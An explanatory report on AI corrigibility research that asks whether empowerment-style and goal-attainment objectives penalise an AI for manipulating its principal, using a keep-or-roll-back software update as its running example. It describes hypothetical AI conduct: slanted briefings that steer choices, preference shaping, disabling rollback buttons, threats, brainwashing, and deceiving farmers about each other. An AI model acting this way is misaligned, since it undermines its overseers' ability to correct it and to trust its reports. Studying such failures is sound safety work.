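# Manipulation of the principal under option-preserving corrigibility objectives

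## Keeping a principal's options open, and influencing which one is chosen

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down, and to help the principal do so. The principal is the person or group the system exists to serve and answer to, such as its developers, a company that runs it or a single user. An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can stop the program and change it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what happens once the program is capable enough to interfere. They were worried because a system that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it by continuing to maximise it, so a change of goal counts as a loss by the standard of its current goal. Unless its designers address this, such a system has a reason to prevent its own correction, which it could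 do by deceiving or manipulating the people in charge.

One family of proposals for corrigible AI uses an option-preserving objective, which scores the AI by what its principal could still bring about rather than by a guess at what the principal wants. An AI with this objective gains nothing by blocking its off switch, since that would remove one of the principal's options. But the AI will usually also brief its principal, answer questions and recommend courses of action, so it can leave every option available and still largely determine which one the principal takes. Whether the objective gives the AI a reason to avoid this influence depends on how one measures what the principal could bring about.

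### Why protect options instead of inferring wants

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that forms no beliefs about anybody's actual goals. The paper gives three reasons for not having the AI work out what the principal wants and pursue it. People's preferences change. Behaviour does not identify them, because different combinations of wants, beliefs and mistakes can lead to the same act. Someone who takes the stairs, for example, may like exercise, distrust the lift or not have seen it. And any prediction of a person's goals remains uncertain. The proposed AI instead considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, and uses a model of the world to calculate how likely the person would be to reach each one. This mostly requires knowing which actions lead to which states, although it still relies on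 assumptions about people's habits, social norms and rationality.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) expect that it will be hard to load human values into a system in advance, because those values are "tacit, contextual, and evolving". They propose instead a system whose one overriding goal is to empower its principal to guide and correct it. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly presents corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human morality.

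Soares and colleagues argue that making the AI uncertain about what people want does not remove the difficulty. They imagine designers who tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect that they can voice their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The system would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The mistake is in the fixed formula the system uses to turn evidence into estimates, so new evidence can change its estimates without correcting the mistake.

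The AI itself can also change people's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) discusses developers whose preferences shift after they deploy a system, for example because an AI that behaves exactly as intended helps moral philosophers make progress. Changing what people want is therefore not a fault in itself. But an objective that includes no estimate of what people want cannot measure such a change, whether it is welcome or unwelcome.

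### Manipulation in the definitions of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues set four minimum conditions for calling a system corrigible:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
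4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Preserving the ability to correct the system and refraining from manipulation are separate items on this list, and a system could do either without the other.

The same paper rejects the most direct way of enforcing the ban, which is to add a penalty for deception and manipulation to the system's goal. The penalty would have to define both terms, and a system that still stood to gain from misleading its programmers would have a reason to search for ways of affecting their beliefs that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues objected to this search even where it would fail, because a well-designed system would not search for such ways at all.

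Their mathematics uses a narrower idea than manipulation in general. In their model, the system acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. Their example of manipulation is an action that sets back the system's ordinary goal and makes a press less likely. They warned that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. A system might put effort into making sure that a subsystem it builds is corrigible, and programmers who see this might become less inclined to press the button. This action also sets back the ordinary goal and makes a press less likely, but it is not manipulative. We therefore cannot tell how an AI influenced a choice from how often people make it.

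The shutdown model also has five requirements of its own, which Nayebi takes as the definition of corrigibility: the AI must shut down when the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue the assigned goal. None of these specifically prohibits manipulation, so an AI that talks its principal into a decision unrelated to the button violates none of them.

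Definitions of corrigibility in ordinary language use a single word to exclude manipulation. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, defines a corrigible agent as one that robustly acts to empower its principal to "freely" fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions. To be free in his sense, the principal must be physically unrestrained, and nothing external may manipulate the principal's values or control how the principal processes information so as to screen off certain outcomes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". To build an agent that meets either definition, a designer would first have to decide which influences on the principal it rules out.

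An AI could avoid the problem by staying silent, but few people want a silent AI. Paul Christiano, in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, wants AI systems to help him stay informed about their behaviour, make better decisions, clarify his preferences and remain in effective control of his resources. An AI that does these things well will change what he chooses.

### Four ways to affect a choice

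An AI can remove an option, change how it presents the options, select what the principal hears about them, or change what the principal wants. Medical ethics drew similar distinctions long before AI research did, because manipulation is commonly thought to undermine the validity of consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains. Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation.

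An AI can directly take an option away from its principal, for example by disconnecting a rollback button or deleting the backup that the button would restore. Option-preserving objectives exist to discourage this.

Presentation can influence a choice without removing any options. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz describe a hypothetical director of food services who rearranges school cafeterias and finds that children more often take food placed at eye level or at either end of the line, even though every dish remains available. Similarly, a physician who describes an operation by its survival rate instead of its mortality rate offers the patient the same two choices. Defaults can have an even stronger effect. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite the organ-donor form, where changing the default greatly increases registrations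 because of inertia and the mental effort of choosing something else.

Thaler and Sunstein call such influence a nudge, which alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options", as quoted in Harvard Law School's *intelligent design*. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. This condition matters because a default that takes a week of paperwork to undo nearly removes the alternative.

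A briefing can consist entirely of true sentences and still favour one side by what it leaves out. Such a briefing would earn the full reward on the component of Nayebi's proposed objective that rewards the AI if every message it sends is true. Yet every briefing leaves something out, so omission alone cannot make one manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from other persuasion by its process, which deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Carroll and colleagues point to covertness as one way of telling the two apart, since people generally know when they are being persuaded, but they report no consensus definition of manipulation. It therefore helps to sort influence first by what it changes. Framing, order, defaults and selective briefing can all change what the principal picks without changing what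 they want, which this report calls choice steering.

Preference shaping changes what the principal wants, and it can be slow. Carroll and colleagues remark that a recommender system cannot make a user addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. Harms describes a starker case, in which an AI's principal likes to get drunk on Friday nights and the AI considers drugging him to change the habit. He would lose no options, and the AI expects that he would afterwards think the change was for the better, even if he learned about the drug. The AI nevertheless rejects the plan and explains its thinking to the principal, who asks it to be even more averse to changing his values without his consent.

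Of these four kinds of influence, only removal closes an option. Steering by presentation, selective persuasion and preference shaping can all leave the principal able to do everything they could do before.

### The running example: keep or roll back

Suppose an update has made an AI system faster but less careful. Its principal can press "keep", which leaves the update in place, or "roll back", which restores the earlier software. Both buttons work. A principal who values speed more wants to keep the update, and one who values carefulness more wants to roll it back. The two preferences are equally likely beforehand. The AI then gives a briefing, after which 99% of principals press "keep".

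Suppose a hundred principals are in this position, and before the briefing fifty want to keep the update and fifty want to remove it.

In version one of the example, the briefing is a case of choice steering, by both framing and selection, and it leaves what the principals want unchanged. It opens with the gains in speed, describes a rollback as losing a month's improvements, and mentions the new errors in an appendix. Fifty principals still want the careful system back, but after the briefing nearly all of them are wrong about which button will restore it. Since only fifty of the hundred want the update, at least 49 of the 99 who press "keep" get the outcome they do not want.

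In version two, the briefing changes what the principals want, which is preference shaping. Principals who valued care an hour ago now value speed, and 99 of the hundred sincerely want to keep the update. All hundred get the outcome they want when they choose, but at least 49 don't get the outcome they wanted before the briefing.

In both versions, a recording of the buttons would show two working buttons, 99 presses of "keep" and one of "roll back". An honest briefing could produce the same recording if the update suited 99 principals in 100. The example rules this out by stipulating even odds beforehand. In practice, someone would have to find out what the principals wanted before the AI spoke to them to rule it out.

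### Entropy and mutual information

The standard measure of open options comes from information theory, and it builds on two simpler quantities. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it, in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so rarer outcomes carry more, and entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

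A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, each carrying log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, so its entropy is 1 bit. If a coin instead lands heads 99 times in 100, heads carries about 0.0145 bits and tails about 6.64, so its entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or roughly 0.081 bits. Tails would be surprising, but it is so rare that a typical flip resolves almost no uncertainty.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains after one has seen the second:

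I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a friend flips the coin in another room and calls out the result. If the coin is fair and the friend always reports correctly, the call removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, a call of "heads" leaves a 10% chance of tails. The remaining entropy is 0.469 bits, so the call has supplied 0.531 bits of information. If the friend always calls "heads" regardless of the result, the call supplies no information.

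| Friend's report | Fair coin | Coin with 99% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| Wrong one time in ten | 0.531 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Always "heads" | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A friend who always reports the opposite of how a fair coin landed also gives a full bit of information per flip, since a listener who knows the habit can recover every result. Mutual information measures how closely two things depend on each other, regardless of whether the dependence runs in a direction anyone would want.

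Mutual information also depends on how often each outcome occurs. The friend who always reports correctly is equally reliable with either coin, but the mutual information falls from 1 bit with the fair coin to 0.081 with the biased one, because the biased coin nearly always lands the same way. Channel capacity, the standard measure of open options, doesn't depend on how often each input is actually chosen, because it is the largest mutual information between inputs and outputs that any way of choosing the inputs could produce.

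## Why channel capacity does not register influence over choices

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to later states of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a goal for agents that have no particular task. They observed that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, that money lets a person do more things, and that an Othello player benefits from having many moves available. In each case the agent can do more later, whatever it turns out to want. The agents in their paper maximise their own empowerment, but an AI with an option-preserving objective could maximise its principal's instead.

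### The definition

The formula for empowerment is:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

- A is the principal's action, such as pressing "keep" or "roll back". It can also be a sequence of actions.
- S′ is the state of the world afterwards. Klyubin and colleagues used the reading of the agent's own sensors after a fixed number of steps, while later authors often use the state itself.
- p(a) is the probability that the principal takes each action.
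- I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the later state.
- "max over p(a)" means the largest value that any choice of p(a) gives.

Calculating the mutual information also requires p(s′|a), the probability of each later state if the principal takes each action. Information theorists call this set of probabilities the channel. Written out in full:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) · p(s′|a) · log₂( p(s′|a) / p(s′) )

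Here p(s′) is the overall probability of a later state, averaged over the actions.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions on a grid. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some squares and lowers the figure slightly. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up.

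### Why the slanted briefing leaves the score at 1 bit

In the running example both buttons work, so anyone who sees whether the fast or the careful software is running afterwards knows which button the principal pressed. The mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the press:

| Share of principals who press "keep" | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.811 bits |
| 90% | 0.469 bits |
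| 99% | 0.081 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

Empowerment is the largest figure that any share could produce, which is 1 bit. It is 1 bit before the briefing, when half the principals would press "keep", and still 1 bit afterwards, when 99% do. This follows from the definition in four steps:

1. The mutual information depends on what each action would do, p(s′|a), and on how likely the principal is to take each action, p(a).
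2. Taking the maximum replaces the principal's actual p(a) with whichever probabilities give the largest result. The score then depends only on what each action would do.
3. A briefing before the press changes how likely the principal is to press each button. It doesn't change what either button does.
4. The briefing therefore cannot change the score.

The argument applies equally to choice steering and preference shaping, because both happen before the principal presses a button. It also covers some threats. Suppose the AI threatens to publish the principal's private emails if she presses "roll back". She can still bring about either of two distinguishable results (the fast software with her emails private, or the careful software with her emails public), so her empowerment is still 1 bit.

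Klyubin and colleagues noted that capacity depends only on the channel, and they distinguished an agent's potential to change the world from the change it actually makes. Their model assumes that the agent's actions do not depend on anything else in the system, which they describe as the agent having "free will". This assumption mattered little in their experiments, where a single agent moved around a grid and nobody tried to influence its moves. It matters much more when an AI computes the empowerment of a person it is also advising.

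Letting the person in the model observe what the AI does and respond to it does not fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment in which the person sees the state of the world at every step and can base each action on everything that has happened so far. But the maximum is taken over every possible way of responding, including ignoring the AI completely. The paper notes that the behaviour that achieves the maximum is "not a model of what the human will do". The AI's behaviour affects the empowerment score only by changing what each of the person's actions leads to.

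### Measuring the principal's real choices instead

A designer could drop the maximum and calculate the mutual information from the choices principals actually make. In the running example, this figure falls from 1 bit before the briefing to about 0.08 bits after it. But it also responds to many harmless things, and it is highest when people choose at random.

The table below compares six groups of a hundred principals. Both buttons work throughout, so every group has 1 bit of empowerment.

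| What the principals want and do | Information in their real choices | Principals who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| 50 want each version, and all press accordingly | 1 bit | 100 |
| 50 want each version, and all toss a fair coin | 1 bit | about 50 |
| 90 want the update, and all press accordingly | 0.469 bits | 100 |
| 90 want the update, and all toss a fair coin | 1 bit | about 50 |
| 50 want each version, and a slanted briefing leads 99 to press "keep" | 0.081 bits | at most 51 |
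| 99 want the update, and all press accordingly | 0.081 bits | 100 |

An AI that maximised this figure would have a reason to stop people from acting on what they want. If 90 of the hundred want the update, the AI could more than double its score by persuading everyone to toss a coin, and about half of them would then get the wrong software. The last two rows show a separate problem. The slanted briefing scores the same as a case where 99 principals want the update and get it, so the AI would be penalised as heavily for having a principal with a clear preference as for slanting the briefing.

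Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain in general why this happens. They prove that the information in a person's real behaviour can never exceed the capacity, and they divide this information into a part explained by the person's goal and a part that comes from randomness. When the principals toss coins, the whole bit comes from randomness. Someone who pursues a goal without randomising contributes only the part explained by the goal, which cannot exceed the goal's entropy. If we already know what a particular principal wants and that she will act on it, we learn nothing new from her press. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore do not treat a gap between capacity and real behaviour as a fault in the person, because closing it generally requires random behaviour, and people pursuing a goal have little reason to behave randomly.

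### Disabled buttons and the start of the action

Capacity does register interference that comes after the press. If the AI disconnects "roll back", both buttons leave the fast software running, and the principal's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. Partial sabotage also lowers it. Suppose "keep" always works but "roll back" sometimes fails and leaves the update in place:

| How often "roll back" fails | Empowerment |
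|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| One time in ten | 0.763 bits |
| Half the time | 0.322 bits |
| Always | 0 bits |

An AI that maximised its principal's empowerment would therefore have a reason to repair the button. It would also have a reason to keep the principal alive, since Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death as a state in which every action has the same effect. Delays also lower empowerment if the designer measures it over a short enough period. If a rollback takes a week of paperwork, the principal has no empowerment over tomorrow's software but 1 bit over next month's.

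These results depend on what the designer counts as the start of the action, which so far has been the button press. Suppose instead that the principals decide at nine o'clock, hear the briefing at ten and press a button at eleven, and that the designer counts the decision at nine as the action. The briefing then comes between the action and its result, so it is part of the channel. Of the fifty principals who decided at nine to roll back, only one still does so at eleven, while all fifty who decided to keep the update keep it. A decision to roll back therefore fails 98% of the time, and the capacity from decisions to software falls from 1 bit to about 0.01.

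This version of the capacity falls after the slanted briefing, whether the briefing misleads the principals or changes what they want. But it would fall just as far after a fair briefing in which the AI revealed a serious fault in the older software and 49 people sensibly changed their minds. It also misses influence from before nine o'clock. If the AI had influenced the principals the previous evening, they would already have decided to keep the update, and the capacity from their decisions would still be 1 bit. Moving the start of the action changes which influences affect the score, but it does not distinguish manipulation from good advice.

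Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, makes a similar objection to a related family of measures. He argues that these measures treat agents as free to choose, even though the agents' decisions have causes. People usually consider those causes when they judge whether someone was manipulated. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, most people will say that the press was Bob's doing. The capacity calculation starts with Ahmed's press, so it leaves out Bob's lie.

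### Turner's measure of how far people can change the AI

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a capacity that begins with the person's whole policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, so a principal's policy includes how she would respond to each possible briefing. The outcome he measures is the AI's own later policy. He calls the result policy-modification corrigibility:

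Corrigibility = max over p(π_H) of I(π_H ; π_AI at time n), given the current state and the AI's current policy

Here π_H is the human's policy now, π_AI is the AI's policy, and n is a later time. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the policies "cognitively accessible" to the human, meaning those the human could actually think of and follow. The score is high if different human policies would lead to many different AI policies. An AI that only copies a person's movements, jumping left when the person jumps left, does not score highly, because its policy stays the same.

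This definition has sensible properties. The score is zero if the AI kills or disables the human before any correction can take place, or if the human has no way to reach the AI. If the human can change only one bit of the AI's policy per turn, the score starts small and can grow over more turns. The score is also higher for a more capable human, who can think of more corrections.

Turner also notes that the measure ignores what the human loses by making a correction, so an AI that kills the human just before installing the policy the human asked for could still score highly. A high score doesn't mean that the AI does as it is told either, because an AI that always installed the opposite of what the human specified would remain fully responsive to the human's policy.

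Turner expects the score to fall when the AI manipulates the human, because the AI's policy will then either stay the same or change in a predictable way. But he leaves open that an AI could manipulate the human into changing the AI's policy in varied ways. In his example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room's walls red or blue. If the AI uses persuasion, it overrides a tentative attempt by the human but not a firm decision, and the score stays the same, since the human could presumably ignore the persuasion with some effort. If the AI uses manipulation, it has some fixed chance of setting the colour whatever the human does and of cancelling any change the human tries to make to the AI, and the score falls.

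The measure registers manipulation in this example because the rules define manipulation as blocking the human's correction. Suppose the human can either install one new AI policy or leave the old one in place. A manipulative act with a 50% chance of cancelling the change reduces the capacity to 0.322 bits, as would a rollback button that fails half the time. Turner acknowledges that he built the override into the rules, and that a real AI would instead exploit the way people make decisions, for instance by giving them biased information.

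The two buttons in the running example change the AI's own software, so Turner's measure applies to them directly. Two possible policies for the principal before the briefing are to press "roll back" whatever the AI says and to press "keep" whatever it says. These lead to different software, so the score is 1 bit if she could follow either one. The score would fall to zero only if the briefing were so effective that every policy she could follow ended with "keep". We cannot tell from the 99 presses of "keep" which case applies, because someone who could have resisted the briefing but did not presses the same button as someone who could not have resisted it.

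Turner describes another loophole. An AI could persuade the human to program different behaviour only for situations that will never arise, and still earn the maximum score. He expects this problem to disappear if the human can install any possible AI policy. He still considers the measure "definitely not safe" for a smart AI to optimise against, and offers it as a way of quantifying one aspect of corrigibility.

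### Options that a person could not use

Capacity can also exceed what a person can use. An online forum participant gave an example in reply to the suggestion that an AI might be corrigible if its goal were a suitable formal version of human empowerment. In the example, the AI gives someone a "control panel of the universe". The person can technically do anything, but isn't clever enough to work out what the controls do, and most of the buttons they are likely to press increase the number of paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in AI safety of a worthless goal that a powerful AI might pursue.

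Suppose the panel has 1,024 buttons, each with a different result, and 1,000 of the results involve making paperclips. The owner has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment. If she can't tell the buttons apart and presses one at random, she will make paperclips about 98% of the time.

The person who made the original suggestion was not too worried. They replied that any model of a rational agent has to include the limits of the agent's intelligence, since otherwise none of its actions make sense. This is a reasonable answer for the measure they were discussing, which was how well a person could achieve various goals if they had them. Calculating that measure requires a model of how people pursue goals, and the model could include their limited understanding. Channel capacity contains no such model, so the reply doesn't defend it.

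The same objector also argued that a superintelligent AI could manipulate a person into valuing nothing except power. The AI would never have to force them to keep their power, because they would still be able to decide otherwise but would choose not to. The proposer agreed that many concepts become fragile when superintelligence is involved, but thought that empowerment might remain well founded for longer than corrigibility.

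Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives a more everyday example of options that nobody can use. Some fairly short sequence of keystrokes, typed online today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by capacity, that money is already about as accessible to you as the money in your bank account, even though you have no feasible way to work out what to type.

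A commenter on Cannell's essay described an AI that exploits this gap by forcing a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions would have an enormous number of different results, but the person couldn't aim for any of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result, in which an AI that maximises capacity prefers to give a person influence that serves none of their goals.

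### When steering raises the score

An objective can fail to deter manipulation without rewarding it. In the running example, the AI's score is 1 bit whether it gives a fair briefing or a slanted one, so maximising that score gives it no reason to prefer either. Its choice could then depend on anything else its training happened to favour, such as approval from users or fewer rollbacks.

Manipulation can raise the AI's score once that score also covers what happens after the choice. Suppose that the faster software would leave the principal with eight distinguishable options next month, or 3 bits, and the careful software would leave four, or 2 bits. Without the briefing, half the principals keep the update, and average empowerment next month is 2.5 bits. With the slanted briefing, 99% keep it and the average is 2.99 bits. An AI that maximises next month's empowerment therefore gains 0.49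 bits by misleading its principals, even though the briefing does not change their empowerment at the moment they choose.

This incentive depends on when the designer measures capacity. A single capacity calculated before the briefing, covering both the press and next month's action, is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, because the principal could reach twelve different results. No briefing can change that figure. But a system that operates for months would probably be scored again in each situation it reaches, and the principal's choices help determine those situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make their comparisons at one fixed state and note that a deployed objective would add up scores over the states that the AI's behaviour leads to, which can change how a policy scores.

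Cannell expects an empowerment-maximising AI to influence people in this way and is largely comfortable with it. He argues that safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us", because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth and influence. He says that using "some clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment looks like an easy gain for such an AI. It might eventually also seek to change aspects of people's minds, which he thinks would probably be in their long-term interest.

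One commenter objected by comparing two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday the person gathers more resources on their own. Both leave the person more empowered, and the commenter asked how the formula could permit one and rule out the other. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would generate wealth more effectively by doing the work itself. He may well be right, but that only makes brainwashing less efficient. The formula does not penalize it, so the AI would still brainwash someone whenever that was the more efficient method.

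Another commenter pointed out that people use up options when they act on what they want. Someone who spends their savings on a house can no longer spend them on anything else. An AI that aims to keep people powerful would prefer that they never spend anything, and would gain by persuading or rewriting them to want power for its own sake. Cannell answered that a person's long-term goals and their long-term empowerment call for nearly the same plan, so the AI would have no incentive to change those goals. But he accepted that empowerment always favours the long term over the short term, and suggested that the AI could learn people's short-term values separately. The AI would then have to guess some of what people want, which option-preserving objectives are meant to avoid.

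### Cannell's defence and Byrnes's answer

Cannell's essay also discusses the capacity formula's assumption that a person is a black box outside the world who can always produce any sequence of actions. This assumption causes most of the trouble in the running example. Real people are part of the world, and something can disable them or limit what they can compute. Cannell calls the resulting problems "Cartesian objections", after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. He argues that they "don't matter much for AI safety", because any powerful AI will have to solve them anyway. An AI that seeks power for itself needs to estimate accurately what it can do, and once there is a workable way to do this, an AI that seeks to empower people can use the same method.

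Byrnes takes this to mean that an AI would learn what it is for the AI itself to be manipulated and then apply the idea to humans. He doubts that the idea would transfer. An AI that wants paperclips will resist having its goal changed because a change would lead to fewer paperclips. Humans, by contrast, often don't know what they want in the long run and are still working it out. When they object to manipulation, they are partly objecting to how someone has interfered with that process. An AI with a fixed goal has no such process to protect, so protecting its own goal would teach it little about protecting people from manipulation.

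Cannell replied that Byrnes had misread him, and that the objections concerned only the technical details of defining empowerment. He expects a powerful AI to have a notion of its own empowerment. But he added that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated", and that an AI maximising human empowerment could find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. In his view every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

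Anyone who gives this reply accepts that maximising empowerment does not rule out manipulation. A better model of the principal would not by itself change the result. An AI that understood its principals perfectly would correctly predict 99 presses of "keep" after the slanted briefing, but it would still calculate 1 bit of empowerment, because the maximum is calculated using even odds instead of the AI's prediction.

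Cannell suggests that the ideal calculation would include only states likely or possible for the person to reach. If all possible states count, pressing "roll back" still counts after the briefing, so the score stays at 1 bit. If only likely states count, the briefing can lower the score by making a rollback unlikely. But a principal's own firm preference for the update would lower it in the same way, and the AI could then raise its score by making her less sure of what she wants.

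## Measures that ask whether each possible goal could be attained

Goal-attainment power includes goals and an account of how people behave, neither of which is part of channel capacity. For each of many goals a person might have, the AI estimates how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it, then combines these probabilities into one score.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this score from conditions they think a measure of a person's power should meet. The score refines the measure in their 2025 paper.

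### How to calculate the score

In these papers, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the careful software is running. A person's capability for a goal, C(g), is the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it, reduced slightly for each step of delay. The score raises each capability to a power, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

Goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

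Someone who can choose any one of eight goals and be sure of reaching it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the score favours reliable results. Suppose one person can choose between two certain results, and another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in total. With ζ = 1, the first person's sum is 1 + 1 and the second person's is four halves, so both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the second person's sum is four quarters, so their score drops to 0 bits.

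Heitzig and Potham require, among other things, that relabeling the goals or adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the score, and that the score rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. They prove that their conditions imply the formula above with ζ greater than 1, and they suggest 2 as a natural choice. The examples below ignore delay and use ζ = 1 unless another value is given, because the score then depends only on the sum of the probabilities.

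### Choice steering lowers the score

The running example has two candidate goals, the fast software and the careful software. Before the briefing, a principal who wants the fast software presses "keep" and gets it, and one who wants the careful software presses "roll back" and gets it. Both capabilities are 1, so the score is log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit.

After the misleading briefing, all fifty principals who want the fast software still get it, but only one of the fifty who want the careful software gets it. The capabilities are now 1 and 0.02, and the score is log₂ 1.02, or about 0.03 bits. The score would be 0 if the briefing had misled everyone who wanted the careful software.

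Empowerment stays at 1 bit in the same situation because it is calculated using whichever way of choosing gives the largest result. Goal-attainment power is calculated from the AI's prediction of what a person with each goal would actually do. Heitzig and Potham note that this prediction can depend on the AI's past actions, since they helped to produce the current state. A briefing can therefore change goal-attainment power without changing either button.

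Goal-attainment power also avoids the problems that arose from measuring the information in people's real choices:

| What the principals want and do | Empowerment | Information in their real choices | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 want each version, and all press accordingly | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50 want each version, and all toss a fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 50 want each version, and a slanted briefing leads 99 to press "keep" | 1 bit | 0.081 bits | about 0.03 bits |
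| 99 want the update, and all press accordingly | 1 bit | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |

An AI can no longer raise its score by persuading people to toss coins. Its score also doesn't drop when its principals have a clear preference, because the 99 who want the update would have pressed "roll back" if they had wanted the careful software.

### What the AI has to know about people

An AI that maximises this score has a reason to inform people. Suppose the principals know what they want but not which button does what, so they press at random. Each goal then has a capability of ½, and the score is 0 bits. An honest explanation of the buttons raises it to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar case in which an AI can perform task A or task B and a person has two buttons. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, the score is 1 bit for a fully rational person. If the AI simply performs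 one of the tasks, the score is 0 bits. If it privately decides what each button will do, the person can only guess, and with ζ = 2 the score is −1 bit. The unlabelled buttons would still provide 1 bit of empowerment.

The score also falls when a person has more options than they can handle. The owner of the control panel with 1,024 indistinguishable buttons had 10 bits of empowerment. If each result is a candidate goal and she presses at random, her capability for each is 1/1,024, and with ζ = 2 her goal-attainment power is −10 bits. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options an AI would offer someone who usually, but not always, picks the option that serves their goal:

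k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here β measures how reliably the principal picks. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the AI would offer about 19 options. But the score depends only on how attainable the goals are, so it gives the AI no reason to offer one set of 19 rather than another. The AI could leave out the option the principal most wants without lowering its score.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI does best by asking once before it obeys. This works because the person is unlikely to make the same slip twice. But someone who presses "keep" because a briefing misled them will press it again when the AI asks them to confirm.

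The formula accepts any model of people the AI might have, but some models would make a misleading briefing look harmless. In the basic version of the 2025 model, people act partly from habit, make random errors and may be wrong about what other people will do, but they know what their own actions lead to. An AI that used this version unchanged would predict that a principal who wants the careful software will usually press "roll back" however slanted the briefing is. It would calculate a score close to 1 bit when the real figure was 0.03. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which people observe only part of the world and act on their beliefs about the rest, which comes closer to what the running example needs.

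Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. This is a serious weakness in a defence against manipulation, because an AI trained to score highly could do so by underestimating how easily people are misled, and would then have no reason to mislead them less.

### When deception raises the score

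Even an AI with an accurate model can sometimes score higher by misleading people. Heitzig and Potham predict in both of their papers that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would leave everyone able to achieve less. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each would take too much water if she knew the other would not retaliate. An AI that tells each farmer to expect retaliation keeps the well from running dry, so both can reach more of their possible goals.

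Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since the AI would do it only when doing so increased people's power overall. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the AI for any difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI's own model predicts. This would discourage the lie to the farmers but would not apply to the slanted briefing, which misleads principals about software rather than about other people.

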